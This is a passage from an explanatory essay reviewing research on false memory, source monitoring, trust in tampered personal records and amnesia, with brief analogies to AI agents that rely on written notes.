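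The simplified model's weak point was its estimate of recollection rejection, which averaged only 0.10 after Liu and Brainerd refitted the data and was exactly zero in 44% of cases. The corresponding estimate from the original three-group method was zero in only 52 of 609 conditions, or about 9%. Liu and Brainerd conclude that the simplified model is valid for the other kinds of retrieval, but they leave open what the recollection rejection parameter measures. They propose that people find it easier to reject a similar item when asked directly whether it is old than when choosing between three labels. They suggest testing this by presenting the three options one after another.

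In *Representation of shared surface information and false memory for abstract versus concrete pictures*, Nieznański, Ford and Obidziński (2023) used both versions of the model in five experiments on coloured shapes and photographs of doors. The two versions led to partly different conclusions about the same experimental change. Estimates of how often people use recollection rejection therefore depend somewhat on the model, but the finding that they sometimes use it is more reliable.

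### Fading traces and phantom recollections

Recollection rejection fails when the verbatim trace is no longer accessible, which can happen within minutes. In the conditions that Liu and Brainerd compared, the chance of verbatim retrieval for old items averaged 0.73 within half a minute of study and 0.44 after a few minutes, while recollection rejection fell from 0.19 to 0.08. In other experiments, verbatim retrieval fell from 0.46 after a few minutes to 0.28 after at least twelve hours, but recollection rejection was already close to zero after a few minutes.

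If people can't silently repeat the words they studied, they may be unable, even a few seconds later, to recall those words and use them to reject similar ones. *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults* describes earlier experiments in which people who could repeat the words had a 39% chance of recollection rejection and falsely recognised 11.5% of similar words. When the researchers prevented silent repetition, the chance of recollection rejection was zero and false recognition rose to 31%.

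Phantom recollection is a different failure, because the false item seems to have a verbatim trace of its own. Someone who seems to remember reading "maple" second on the list, in capital letters, has no reason to search for "oak". In one experiment with lists of associated words and the three-group method, phantom recollection accounted for about 75% of false recognitions of the missing word, and vaguer familiarity accounted for 24%. Phantom recollection was still the main cause a week later.

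The same paper reports a new experiment with 34 adults and 38 children. They heard and saw eight words on a theme such as the forest, did a task with digits for several seconds, and then judged new and old words. Adults falsely recognised 47% of the related new words and children 42%. Phantom recollection accounted for half of the adults' false recognitions but only 16% of the children's. The adults also retrieved verbatim traces of the studied words about twice as often as the children (0.47 compared with 0.23), so people with better verbatim memory aren't necessarily safer from vivid false memories. But the analysis assumed that recollection rejection was zero, so the experiment can't show how often either group used it successfully.

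### Judging where a memory came from

An accurate memory can still mislead someone about what happened if they mistake a thought for an event. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out a framework for how people decide where a memory came from. An encyclopedia entry with the same title gives the example of someone deciding whether they took a pill or only thought about taking it.

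According to the framework, memories don't usually come with a label for their source, so people infer it from how much they remember of sights and sounds, the place and time, feelings, and the mental effort that went into producing the memory. Memories of real events tend to have more sensory detail, and memories of imagined events tend to have more traces of the thinking behind them. Someone who remembers the cold water and the bitter taste concludes that they took the pill, while someone who mainly remembers telling themselves not to forget it concludes that they may not have. This judgement is often quick, but people can also search for other memories, such as seeing the bottle still sealed at lunchtime, or ask whether the event is plausible.

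The quick judgement needs only one trace of the event, because the person compares that trace's qualities with a general idea of what real and imagined memories are like. The slower search is more like recollection rejection, because a memory of the sealed bottle can contradict the memory of taking the pill.

An experiment in *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information* (Tousignant, Hall and Loftus, 1986) directly tested how well people could name the source of a detail they remembered. The researchers showed 180 students 24 slides of a man bumping into a woman in the street and stealing her wallet. The students then read an account of the incident, supposedly by a graduate student whose writing they had to assess. For half of them, the account included false details, such as green vegetables in the victim's shopping bag. The students later read short descriptions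 of objects and said whether they had come across each one in the slides, in the account, in an earlier test, or nowhere.

Of the students who had read about the green vegetables, 32% said they had seen them in the slides, compared with 8% of those who hadn't read about them. For a display of shoes in a shop window, which was also absent from the slides, the figures were 24% and 8%. Students may have pictured the vegetables while reading and later mistaken the mental image for a slide, which is the failure the framework predicts when people imagine something vividly. The experiment can't rule out that some of them remembered the vegetables without any mental image and guessed the source.

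Real sensory detail can mislead people too. Someone who takes the same pill every morning may clearly remember the cold water from yesterday and think they have taken today's pill. The memory is of a real event, so checking only whether it was perceived or imagined won't reveal the mistake.

### Expecting vivid detail

Recollection rejection and source monitoring both use something a person remembers, but people can also use the fact that they don't remember something. Israel and Schacter first found signs of this in 1997 with the word lists that lead people to remember "sleep". As *Metacognition and false recognition in Alzheimers disease* explains, one group heard each word and saw a picture of it, while another heard the same words and saw them in print. The picture group falsely recognised fewer related words and fewer unrelated ones.

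The result for unrelated words is more telling, because a new word that resembles nothing on the lists has no studied counterpart that a person could recall to reject it. Israel and Schacter suggested that people who have studied pictures expect to remember a picture for every old word, so they reject a word when no picture comes to mind.

Schacter, Israel and Racine (1999), in *Suppressing False Recognition in Younger and Older Adults*, called this rule the distinctiveness heuristic and tested it with 36 students and 36 people aged 61 to 74. Everyone heard 14 lists of 12 associated words. Half of each age group saw a line drawing with each word, and the other half saw the printed word. The test had 28 studied words, 14 related lures and 21 words from lists they hadn't studied. The picture and word groups correctly recognised almost the same proportion of studied words, but in both age groups,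 people who had seen pictures falsely recognised far fewer lures.

Pictures might also have helped by leaving better traces of individual words, even if people used no heuristic about missing detail. To test this, Schacter and colleagues ran a second experiment with study conditions that kept people from using the heuristic effectively. The benefit of pictures disappeared in both age groups. If better traces alone had been responsible, some of the benefit should have remained.

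Older people may retain this heuristic better than recollection rejection. In the conditions that Liu and Brainerd reviewed, the estimate for recollection rejection averaged 0.19 in younger adults and 0.11 in older ones, although several studies found no reliable difference. The heuristic may be easier because a person only has to notice that no picture comes to mind, and doesn't have to recall a particular old word. But like recollection rejection, it is vulnerable to phantom recollection. Someone who seems to remember a picture of a person sleeping has the detail they expected, so they accept the word.

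### Inferring from the absence of a memory

People use the same reasoning outside word lists. Someone who finds a photograph of a stranger's wedding on their phone may say, "I was never there, I'd remember that." Schacter and colleagues credit Strack and Bless (1994) with the general point that when something is so memorable that people are confident they would remember it, having no memory of it is evidence that it didn't happen.

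This inference uses no trace of the event at all. It uses a belief about one's own memory, namely that the event would have left a trace that would come to mind now. How strong the evidence is depends on whether that belief is true. Let m be the probability that the person would remember the event if it had happened. If the event was as likely as not beforehand, and if the person never seems to remember things that didn't happen, then the probability that it happened despite the missing memory is

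(1 − m) / (2 − m)

As an illustration, if m is 0.9, the chance that the event happened is about 9%, so the person can be fairly confident that it didn't. If m is 0.3, the chance is 41%, so the missing memory is only weak evidence that the event didn't happen. A person who believes that m is 0.9 when it is really 0.3 will therefore dismiss many events that did happen.

The belief can be wrong for several reasons. The learner driver who was looking in the mirror when the cyclist passed never saw the cyclist, so m was zero from the start. The learner might still say, "I'd remember a cyclist", and most people probably would remember one they had seen. Other events make too little impression, so not remembering locking the front door is poor evidence that it is unlocked. And a trace that was good enough a month ago may not be today, so the person may also have to adjust for the delay.

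The formula also shows that mixing memorable and forgettable events weakens the inference but doesn't make it useless. Suppose that people remember a picture 90% of the time, but only half of the studied words had one. Then m is 0.45, and when no picture comes to mind, the probability that the word was on the list falls from 50% to about 35%. Dodson and Schacter, in *Aging and Strategic Retrieval Processes*, found that a mixture can help. In their tests, the new words appeared twice so that they would feel familiar the second time. Younger and older adults who had studied either pictures alone or a mixture of pictures and words falsely recognised fewer of these repeated words than people who had studied only words.

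### Noticing a conflict while reading

In most of these experiments, the experimenter asks people whether they remember an item. People who read a report of an event they witnessed get no such prompt. To resist a false detail in the report, they have to recall the original detail while reading and notice that the two conflict, which Tousignant and colleagues call discrepancy detection. They can do this with any trace of the event that contains the original detail.

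The false account of the wallet theft contained seven details that conflicted with the slides. For example, it described a restaurant sign instead of a tavern sign and gave the victim's red-haired friend black hair. On a two-choice test, students who had read the false account chose the false detail 44% of the time, compared with 29% for students who had read a neutral one. The misled students were also more confident in these wrong answers than the other students were. On a scale from 1 (certain) to 3 (guessing), they averaged 1.52 for wrong answers and 1.44 for right ones, so their confidence was little help in telling the two apart.

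Students who had read the false account more slowly made fewer mistakes about the source of the details, although the correlation was modest (0.25). In the test with two answers, reading speed made no reliable difference. Slow and fast readers might also have differed in other ways, such as how careful they are in general, so Tousignant and colleagues ran three more experiments.

In one experiment, 120 students read an account with one false detail, that the friend had black hair. The researchers then asked them whether they had noticed any discrepancy with the slides. The hair was mentioned by 12% of the slower half of readers and by one person in the faster half. In the next experiment, the researchers told half of 90 students to read slowly and the other half to read as fast as they could. 11% of the slow readers mentioned the hair, and none of the fast readers did. In the last experiment,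 students who had to read slowly were also more resistant to false details in a later test.

These results support the idea that slower reading helps people notice conflicts and that noticing them protects memory. But the researchers measured noticing and resistance in different experiments, so they didn't show that the people who noticed a false detail were the ones who resisted it. Slower reading could also have helped people remember which details came from the account.

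Forgetting alone doesn't explain why so few students noticed the conflict. Many probably had a memory that could have corrected the account but didn't use it. In the first experiment, 74% of the students who had read the neutral account correctly chose red hair over black. If those who didn't remember guessed, about 48% must have remembered (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.5 = 0.74). Yet only about 7% of the students in the second experiment reported the conflict. This comparison is rough, because it involves different people and because a question that offers "red" as an answer is a better reminder than an account that mentions only black.

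Earlier studies that Tousignant and colleagues cite found several conditions that affect whether people use such a memory. More people accepted false details when more time had passed since the event. People were also more likely to accept a false moustache if it was mentioned in passing, in a question about whether the intruder had spoken to the professor, than if the question was about the moustache itself. In a 1982 experiment by Greene, Flynn and Loftus, people who were warned about false information immediately before reading an account read it more slowly and remembered the event more accurately.

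## How often do people notice that their own written record is wrong?

Most of the students who read about the wallet theft missed the false details in the account, even though they thought a stranger had written it. When psychologists secretly change a record that people typed themselves less than a minute earlier, most people accept the changed version, including some who don't remember the false entry at all. Many later remember that entry as part of the event.

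### A word added to a typed list

*Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with 72 psychology students at the University of Waterloo. The students heard about 20 unrelated words, one every four seconds, and typed each into a text file. The researcher then switched off their screen, and they counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds. When the screen came back on, they wrote down on paper the words they had heard, and they could consult the file as they did so. They also rated how confident they were that each word had been on the list, from 0% to 100%.

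Three rounds went as the students expected, which gave them good reason to trust the file. In the fourth, the researcher added a word to the file while they were counting. The word went at the top of the list for half the students and in the middle for the rest. It was unrelated to the other words, and the lists varied in length so that counting the entries wouldn't reveal the change.

All 72 students copied out the added word. Students' average confidence in it was 79% when it was in the middle of the list, not far below the 89% for words they had really heard, and 46% when it was at the top.

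The researchers then asked increasingly pointed questions. When asked whether anything had stood out in the final list, 36% of the students with the word at the top clearly described the change, compared with 8% of those with the word in the middle. Finally, the researchers said they might have added a word and asked the students to pick it out. The word was found by 53% of the first group and 28% of the second. Guessing would succeed about 5% of the time, so if everyone who didn't know guessed at random, about half of the first group and a quarter of the second knew which word had been added.

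These rates are far lower than in the plumber example, which assumed that a person notices every disagreement between note and memory. Under that assumption, an independent memory cut undetected errors from 5% of notes to 0.1%. A reader who finds only 28% of the wrong notes still has undetected errors in 3.6% of notes. For a reader who finds 8%, like the students who hadn't yet heard that a word might be false, the figure is 4.6%. Even with a second trace, that reader misses almost as many errors as a single-trace agent.

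### Copying a word without remembering it

Of the 36 students with the added word at the top, 17 copied it and then gave it a confidence of 0%. Two of the 36 with the word in the middle did the same. These students didn't remember hearing the word, which was evidence against the file, but they still put it on their list.

Risko and colleagues offer several explanations. The students may have used the file to decide what to write and their own experience to rate their confidence. A student could infer from the file that a word was on the list and still honestly report not remembering it. Or the students may have thought the task was to copy the file, and used the ratings to express what they really believed. There was also no penalty for writing down a doubtful word.

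To find out whether copying had inflated the result, the researchers ran a third experiment, with 120 students, that involved no copying. The students could consult their file while they judged, one word at a time, whether each word had been on the list, on a scale from "definitely not" to "definitely". They accepted the added word 78% of the time and real words 98% of the time. For the added word, about three-quarters chose "definitely", about a fifth chose "definitely not", and hardly anyone chose an answer in between. Copying may therefore explain why nobody left the word out in the first experiment, but even without copying, most students said they had heard it.

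Nearly every word in this test was real, though, so students could have fallen into the habit of answering "definitely". Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021) raise this problem in *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*. They avoid it in an online experiment by telling people to type only the words they thought had been on the list. The first time a word was added, about 71% of the 160 participants still typed it.

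Some students who accepted the added word may have noticed something unusual about it. In the third Waterloo experiment, students who accepted an added word in the middle of the list took an average of 1.56 seconds to answer, compared with 1.09 seconds for those who accepted a real word in the same position. The difference was smaller and less reliable at the top of the list. The researchers hadn't made a specific prediction about response times, so this evidence is tentative.

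### What people remember after using the altered file

In the second Waterloo experiment, 40 students did the original copying task with the extra word in the middle. They then counted backwards for another 30 seconds and took a surprise test without the file. For each word in the test, they had to say whether they had heard it on the final list. They said yes to the added word 60% of the time, to words that had really been on that list 66% of the time, and to new words 2.5% of the time.

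Comparing the added word with new words exaggerates the effect, because the students had just read and written down the added word but had never seen the new words in the experiment. Words from the third list are a fairer comparison, because the students had heard and typed those too. The students wrongly assigned 40% of these words to the final list. The gap between 60% and 40% was no longer statistically reliable once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

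The third experiment gave similar results, but the students distinguished the added word from real ones somewhat better:

| | Exp. 1, top | Exp. 1, middle | Exp. 2, middle | Exp. 3, top | Exp. 3, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 36 | 36 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Accepted the added word with the file | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77% | 78% |
| Picked it out when told of a possible change | 53% | 28% | 28% | 27% | 18% |
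| Accepted it later without the file | not tested | not tested | 60% | 50% | 45% |

The advantage of the top position largely disappeared in the third experiment. It may have arisen partly because students were generally unsure about first words, since those in the first experiment were also less confident about a real word at the top. The trick works only once per student, so each could give only one response to an added word, which makes all of these percentages fairly imprecise.

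Many students may have remembered the word accurately but later thought they had heard it, when they had seen it in the file. Because that memory came from the file, they could no longer use it to correct the file.

Students who doubted the false word were less likely to accept it later, but some came to believe it within minutes. In the third experiment, 26% of the students who had rejected the word with the file in view later accepted it, compared with 54% of those who had accepted it at first. In the second experiment, 42% of the students who had given the word less than 50% confidence later accepted it, compared with 76% of those who had given it at least 50%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Perhaps the students who changed their minds still found the word familiar after they had forgotten why they doubted it.

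### How relying on a file weakens memory

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a shopping list, to reduce mental work. It often makes people more accurate overall, because saved information doesn't fade as memory does. But people who expect to have a file later remember less without it. Risko and colleagues cite 2011 experiments by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner that found this effect, and several later studies found it too. People probably remember less because they make less effort to memorise what they have saved.

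The loss probably affects exact items more than general meaning. Lu, Kelly and Risko reported in 2020 that offloading increases false recall, and in 2021 that it doesn't reduce the benefit people get from a list organised into categories. Both results would make sense if people who save a list still take in its gist but store fewer verbatim traces.

The Waterloo students needed a verbatim trace to notice the added word, because their lists had no theme and one more unrelated word fitted in. Risko and colleagues suspect that "apple" would have been easier to notice in a list of words about sleep, but that people would often accept "sleep" itself. People who remember the gist of an event can spot an entry that doesn't belong, such as a restaurant bill from a city they have never visited. To reject a plausible entry, such as an extra guest at a dinner they did attend, they need to remember the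 details, which they are most likely to have relied on the file to store.

Relying on a file also makes it harder to draw conclusions from a missing memory. Someone who tried to memorise 20 words can be suspicious of one that feels unfamiliar, but someone who relied on the file expects many of the words to feel unfamiliar, so one more isn't alarming. Pereira and colleagues compare this to an experiment by Scoboria and others, in which people became more likely to believe that a childhood event had happened to them after they heard that it was common and that people often forget such things.

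It is hard to say how well the Waterloo results apply outside the laboratory. The researchers argue that the results underestimate the danger, because typing the words helped the students remember them and less than a minute passed before they saw the file again. Most people reread their notes after days or months. On the other hand, a list of unrelated words is harder to remember than most things people write down. The owner of the diary can remember a quarrel as well as a payment, and a false entry that conflicts with the quarrel should be easier to notice than a false word in a list.

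The experiments also gave students a particularly good chance of catching the error from the second trace, because the error entered the file after they had heard the words. A mishearing would have affected both traces.

### Lowering trust in the file

Pereira and colleagues tried two ways of making people more careful, the first of which was to tell them about the tampering. After the fourth list, the researchers told participants which word had been added and asked whether they had noticed. They then gave participants a fifth list with another added word. The first experiment used a recognition test with 32 students. The second was the online experiment with 160 people, only half of whom were told about the tampering.

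The third experiment tested the effect of expecting to have the file, with another 160 people. Before the fourth list, the researchers warned half of them that the file wouldn't be available in the test, so they had reason to memorise the words. Everyone then got the file anyway, with a word added. For comparison, the table shows how often people accepted the real word just before the added one.

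| | Accepted the added word | Accepted the real word before it |
|---|---|---|
| Exp. 1, before hearing of the tampering | 94% | 100% |
| Exp. 1, after hearing of it | 72% | 100% |
| Exp. 2, before hearing of the tampering | 78% | 93% |
| Exp. 2, after hearing of it | 41% | 90% |
| Exp. 2, same two lists with no notice | 65%, then 58% | 94%, then 88% |
| Exp. 3, expecting to have the file | 66% | 94% |
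| Exp. 3, not expecting to have it | 44% | 91% |

Both methods made people less likely to accept the added word, and neither made them noticeably more likely to reject a real one. General suspicion of the file would have made them reject more real words too. People who didn't expect to have the file were also better at picking out the false word when asked (75%, compared with 54%).

The two methods may work differently. People who didn't expect to have the file said they relied more on their own memory in the test, whereas hearing about the tampering didn't change how much people said they relied on it. But the notice came before the fifth list, so it could also have led people to memorise that list better. In the third experiment, the unexpected return of the file may have made people suspicious.

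More than 40% of people still accepted the false word under the most favourable conditions. This isn't necessarily unreasonable. Suppose that an entry in a file has a chance p of being genuine, and that a person would remember it with probability m if it were. If the person doesn't remember it, and never falsely remembers entries, the chance that it is genuine anyway is

p × (1 − m) / (1 − p × m)

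When p is 0.5, this is the formula for the missing memory of a wedding. A trusted file has a much higher p. If p is 0.99 and m is 0.7, roughly the rate at which the Waterloo students recognised real words without the file, an entry that the person doesn't remember is still 97% likely to be genuine. If the person learns that one of about 20 entries is false, p falls to 0.95 and the chance that the unremembered entry is genuine falls to 85%, so accepting it is still more likely to be right than rejecting it.

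| Chance that an unremembered entry is genuine (illustrative) | Would remember 70% of genuine entries | Would remember 90% of genuine entries |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of entries are genuine | 97% | 91% |
| 95% of entries are genuine | 85% | 66% |

Less trust in the record and a better memory each reduce the confidence that the entry deserves, and the two together reduce it most. Even in the last cell of the table, a missing memory only justifies checking the entry another way. To reject the entry outright, the person needs a memory that contradicts it, such as remembering that two words were adjacent when the entry now has a third between them.

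People also differ in how readily they believe their files. In the second experiment, those who left out the first added word had accepted 80% of the real words in the three earlier rounds, compared with 93% for those who included it. Some of the people who seemed good at detecting the false word may have been reluctant to endorse any word, including words they had really heard.

### Altered statements and opinions

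A witness statement is closer to the notes that people rely on outside the laboratory. In *Memory blindness*, Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues (2016) showed people slides of a crime, then recorded what they remembered or asked them to pick the suspect from a line-up. They later showed the participants altered versions of their own answers. Most participants did not notice the changes, and their memories shifted to match the altered answers.

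*Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory*, a master's thesis (Cochran, 2015), describes in detail what appears to be the first of these experiments. Students watched a three-minute slideshow in which a man steals a woman's wallet, then answered ten questions on 15-point scales. After about 15 minutes of personality questionnaires, they saw their answers again, but the researchers had moved three of them by four points. A student who had put the thief's height at 5 feet 10 inches might see 6 feet instead. The students also had to answer a follow-up question for each answer, such as the brand of the thief's jacket, so they couldn't easily skip the false information. After another delay, they answered the original questions again.

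The analysis covered 165 students. They gave exactly the same answer as before to 59% of the unaltered questions and 39% of the altered ones. When they changed their answer to an altered question, they moved towards the false answer 81.5% of the time. On average, they moved about one point, or a quarter of the way to the false answer.

Cochran told half of the students that the answers they were reviewing came from another participant. The alterations had a larger effect on this group by one measure, and the other measure showed no difference between the groups. So people were no more easily misled by answers they thought were their own than by answers they thought were someone else's. Cochran suggests that people who believed the answers were their own could sometimes notice the alterations, which would have partly protected them.

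How many students did notice is less clear. Only 4% mentioned anything related to the alterations when asked whether the study had seemed odd. Up to 36% may have been suspicious, but this counts everyone who picked the study's true purpose from four options, and a quarter of people would pick it by guessing. Both figures also include the students who thought they were reading someone else's answers. And a student who had guessed the thief's height from a vague impression that he was fairly tall had no precise memory that could contradict a two-inch change.

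*This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014) describes an experiment by Sagana and others that used a larger change, a swapped face. Pedestrians picked someone they had met from a line-up, then had to explain why they had chosen a different person, whom they hadn't picked. At the time, 68.3% didn't object, and 39.8% still reported nothing unusual in a questionnaire afterwards. People who had picked the right person were more likely to report the swap afterwards than those who had picked the wrong one, as we would expect if a better memory makes a false record easier to notice.

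People can even miss a reversal of their political opinions. Cochran describes a survey in which Hall, Johansson and Strandberg used a hidden sticky pad to replace some of the printed statements, so that a person who had agreed that governments shouldn't monitor email now seemed to have agreed that they should. Participants noticed fewer than half of the reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of a view they had just expressed. Comparing the sheet with their current opinions should have been enough to notice a reversal, even if they had forgotten their original answers.

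Another experiment that Cochran reviews measured noticing a change and resisting it in the same people, whereas Tousignant and colleagues had measured them in separate groups. Merckelbach, Jelicic and Pieters had people rate how often they experienced each of 90 psychological symptoms. The researchers then raised two of each person's ratings by two points on a five-point scale and asked them to explain those ratings. Sixty-three percent accepted both changes. A week later, these people rated the altered symptoms higher than unaltered ones, while people who had noticed a change did not. The two groups had reported similar symptoms at the start, but those who noticed may have had a clearer idea of their symptoms, which could have protected them even if they hadn't detected the change.

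### Typing errors hidden by the screen

The records in these experiments contradicted what people consciously remembered, or should have remembered. In *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists*, Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump (2010) tested whether a record could also contradict a skill. They asked skilled typists to type words on a computer that corrected some of their errors on the screen and inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly.

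When asked whether they had made an error, the typists tended to go by the screen, taking credit for words the computer had corrected and blame for errors it had inserted. But they slowed down after their own errors, even when the screen showed the correct word, and didn't slow down after inserted ones. Logan and Crump concluded that typists detect errors in two ways, one based on what appears on the screen and the other on their keystrokes.

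Typists' slowing after an error is a different kind of procedural evidence from Molaison's drawing of the star, which improved over days of practice. The slowing concerns a keystroke from a moment ago and soon passes. It indicates that a letter was wrong but not which letter it was. Within those limits, it was more accurate than the typists' own reports because it didn't depend on the screen.

The typists didn't use this evidence when they judged their own work, just as 17 of the Waterloo students didn't use the fact that they had no memory of a word when they decided whether to write it down. Someone with a log of the time between keystrokes could have found errors that the typists sincerely denied making.

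## What happens when a person has only the notes?

The students who copied a false word from their own file usually had some memory that could have corrected it. People with severe amnesia often have no such memory, because they can no longer form lasting conscious memories of new events. In the worst cases, they forget an event within seconds. The cause is usually a brain infection, an injury or a stroke. If people with this condition keep a diary, it is nearly their only record of their recent past, so they are the nearest human equivalent of a single-trace agent.

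### Clive Wearing's diary

In March 1985, a viral infection of the brain left the English musician Clive Wearing with a memory span of seconds and destroyed most of his memories of his earlier life. *The Abyss* (Sacks, 2007) describes the journal he started soon afterwards, which consisted almost entirely of statements that he had just woken up. One afternoon he wrote that he was "properly awake" at 2:10, "finally awake" at 2:14 and "completely awake" at 2:35. He also wrote that he had woken for the first time at 9:40 p.m., "despite my previous claims". He then crossed this out and wrote that he had been fully conscious at 10:35, for the first time in many weeks. He was still doing this on 13 January 1990, when, according to GOOD's *His memory resets every 30 seconds*, he recorded waking for the first time at 7:46 a.m. and crossed it out at 7:47.

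Sacks's case histories call for some caution. Nautilus' *The Confabulations of Oliver Sacks* reports that his unpublished journals suggest he invented parts of some patients' stories. But Sacks isn't the only source on Wearing. Jonathan Miller filmed Wearing in 1986, and Wearing's wife, Deborah, published a memoir about him in 2005.

Wearing didn't believe his own diary, even though he had no memory to check it against. He seems to have recognised at least some of the entries as his own, since he called them "my previous claims", but he didn't accept that he had really been awake when he wrote them. He felt that he had only just become conscious, and he trusted this feeling over the diary. He had the feeling because he had no memory trace of the earlier hours.

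The formula for an unremembered entry in a file helps to explain the mistake. Wearing had almost no chance of remembering a genuine event, so his missing memory was no evidence against the diary. But most people would certainly remember having been awake an hour ago. To use illustrative numbers, someone who puts their chance of remembering it at 99.9%, but doesn't remember it, should give even a 99% reliable entry only a 9% chance of being genuine. Wearing's conclusion would have been reasonable for a person with a normal memory. To avoid the mistake, he needed to know that he had amnesia, which he kept forgetting. The agents in the AI Village are better off in this respect because every prompt includes a staff-written description of their situation.

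Other people with amnesia draw better conclusions. Sacks writes that they can infer from an empty coffee cup, or from diary entries in their own handwriting, that they have been doing something, and that they usually make plausible guesses. Sacks thought Wearing couldn't do this because Wearing's perceptions vanished almost as soon as he had them, and he also suspected frontal lobe damage. Early in the illness, Deborah found Wearing holding a chocolate in one palm and repeatedly covering it with his other hand. He could feel that the chocolate hadn't moved, which was good evidence that it was the same one, but each time he lifted his hand he insisted that it was new.

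Clive did not reject every record. When Sacks asked Deborah to show him her memoir, Clive was astonished that she had written a book and delighted that it was dedicated to him. He reacted this way several times within a few minutes. Nothing he felt contradicted the book, so he would presumably have believed a forged dedication too.

### Mistakes that come back as answers

Wearing is one man with unusually severe damage, but psychologists have also studied groups of people with amnesia to find out whether they can eliminate their own mistakes. In *When implicit learning fails*, Baddeley and Wilson (1994) proposed that eliminating errors is one of the main functions of conscious memory. They gave people the first letters of words that had many possible endings. In the "errorful" condition, people guessed before they learned the answer, while in the "errorless" condition, the researchers told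 them the answer immediately. The researchers then tested people's memory for the words nine times.

All 16 people with amnesia learned better when they hadn't guessed. Gopi, Wilding and Madan (2022) report in *Memory rehabilitation* that healthy young and older adults also did better in this errorless condition, but that it helped the people with amnesia significantly more.

Suppose a researcher shows someone the letters "BL", the answer is "blind", and the person first guesses "bleak". The guess makes "bleak" more likely to come to mind the next time they see "BL". Psychologists call this implicit memory, meaning memory that affects what people do without their recalling the experience behind it, and amnesia largely spares it. A person with a normal memory may also recall the researcher saying that "bleak" was wrong, and can then reject it. A person with amnesia has only a tendency to think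 of "bleak" and a similar tendency to think of "blind".

*What is the locus of the errorless-learning advantage?* (Page, Wilson and colleagues, 2005) reports two experiments that tested this explanation. The first involved 23 people with memory impairments. The nine most severely impaired could recall nothing of a short story after a delay. In the errorful condition, people guessed up to three times, then heard the right answer and wrote it down. They went through the whole list three times. When later asked for the first word that came to mind for each pair of letters, the severely impaired group produced an average of 0.8 of six answers in the errorful condition and 2.2 in the errorless condition. Asking them to remember the word they had written down made little difference (0.7 and 1.9).

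People without brain injuries guessed about 1.3 of 15 words from a similar set they had never seen, or about half a word in six. So when the severely impaired people had also made wrong guesses, they did little better than someone who had never seen the words, even after writing down the right answer three times.

In the second experiment, Page and colleagues showed people single words and asked whether they had written each one down. Some of the words were wrong guesses the person had said aloud but not written. In the errorless condition people had made no guesses, so the researchers used another patient's wrong guesses.

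| Said they had written the word down | Severe, errorful | Moderate, errorful | Severe, errorless | Moderate, errorless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 78% | 89% | 91% | 81% |
| Wrong guesses (own if errorful, another patient's if errorless) | 50% | 76% | 26% | 37% |
| New words with other first letters | 9% | 11% | 19% | 13% |

Both groups were good at rejecting completely new words, so they had some trace of the session. But they mistook many of their own errors for correct answers, and the people with milder impairments did so more often than those with severe ones. Remembering somewhat better that a word had come up didn't help them if they couldn't remember that it was wrong.

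Page and colleagues also measured directly whether people could remember where they had met a word. People rated some words for pleasantness and others for how easy they were to picture. A few minutes later, the severely impaired group named the right task for 46 of the 77 words they recognised, which isn't reliably better than tossing a coin. The moderately impaired group was right about 62 of 91, and people without memory impairments about 112 of 123. (The two impaired groups were small and didn't differ reliably from each other, so some of the severely impaired people may have had a little of this memory left.)

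These results are fairly direct evidence that people need conscious memory to eliminate their own mistakes. The patients had been corrected and had written down the right answer, but they still tended to repeat the error. A written note has an advantage here over implicit memory because a writer can put "wrong" next to "bleak", and the label lasts as long as the word does. But the writer has to know about the error when writing the note.

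### A dispute about the mechanism

Hunkin, Squires and colleagues (1998) disputed that implicit memory is responsible. In *Are the benefits of errorless learning dependent on implicit memory?*, they also compared errorful and errorless learning, then gave people two tests. The first measured implicit memory by asking people to complete a fragment such as "– – T – S –" with any word that fitted. In the second, people tried to remember the learned word from its first two letters. Errorless learning helped only in the second test, and performance on the two tests was uncorrelated. They concluded that errorless learning works by protecting whatever conscious memory people with amnesia still have.

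Page and colleagues object that the fragment test couldn't have detected the harm from earlier errors. If the answer was "artist" and someone had wrongly guessed "arches" and "arrows", neither guess fits the fragment, so neither can compete with the right word. They also argue that a conscious memory detailed enough to separate answers from errors would make guessing harmless, while a vaguer one would bring both to mind without distinguishing them, as implicit memory is supposed to do. I think this argument largely succeeds. The dispute matters less for written notes than it first appears, since on either account the patients repeat their errors because they can't remember which answers were wrong.

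The practical value of errorless learning is more doubtful. Middleton and Schwartz, in *Errorless Learning and Spaced Retrieval in Cognitive Rehabilitation*, point out that the errorful conditions were artificially bad. Researchers encouraged people to guess when they might have preferred not to answer, and if someone guessed correctly, the researchers often changed the answer to a different word, which no therapist would do. People with mild or moderate impairments can learn as well or better when they make errors, and people often learn routes better by trial and error. Hunkin and colleagues themselves found significant forgetting over 48 hours after errorless learning but not after errorful learning.

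One likely reason is that trying to recall something is good practice. Middleton and Schwartz describe an experiment by Haslam, Hodder and Yates in which people with memory impairments learned more from tests at increasing intervals than from standard errorless learning. For someone who can remember which attempts failed, this practice may be worth a few mistakes. In *Errorless learning in the rehabilitation of memory in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, Roberts, Jones and Clare found no significant benefit from errorless learning of word lists in people with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that falls short of dementia. The difference in results between errorless learning and learning with errors was related to how well people monitored their own errors, which fits Baddeley and Wilson's proposal.

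### Notebooks, pagers and phones

Therapists usually can't restore a damaged memory, so they often teach people to rely on an external store. Sohlberg and Mateer, whose work Gopi and colleagues review, trained a 19-year-old with severe memory impairment to use a notebook with sections for appointments, daily activities, names, feelings and other information. He first learned what the sections were for, then how to write in them, and finally how to use the notebook in everyday life. After six months of intensive training, he could use it on his own. His memory was as poor as before, but he needed little daily help and got more done at work.

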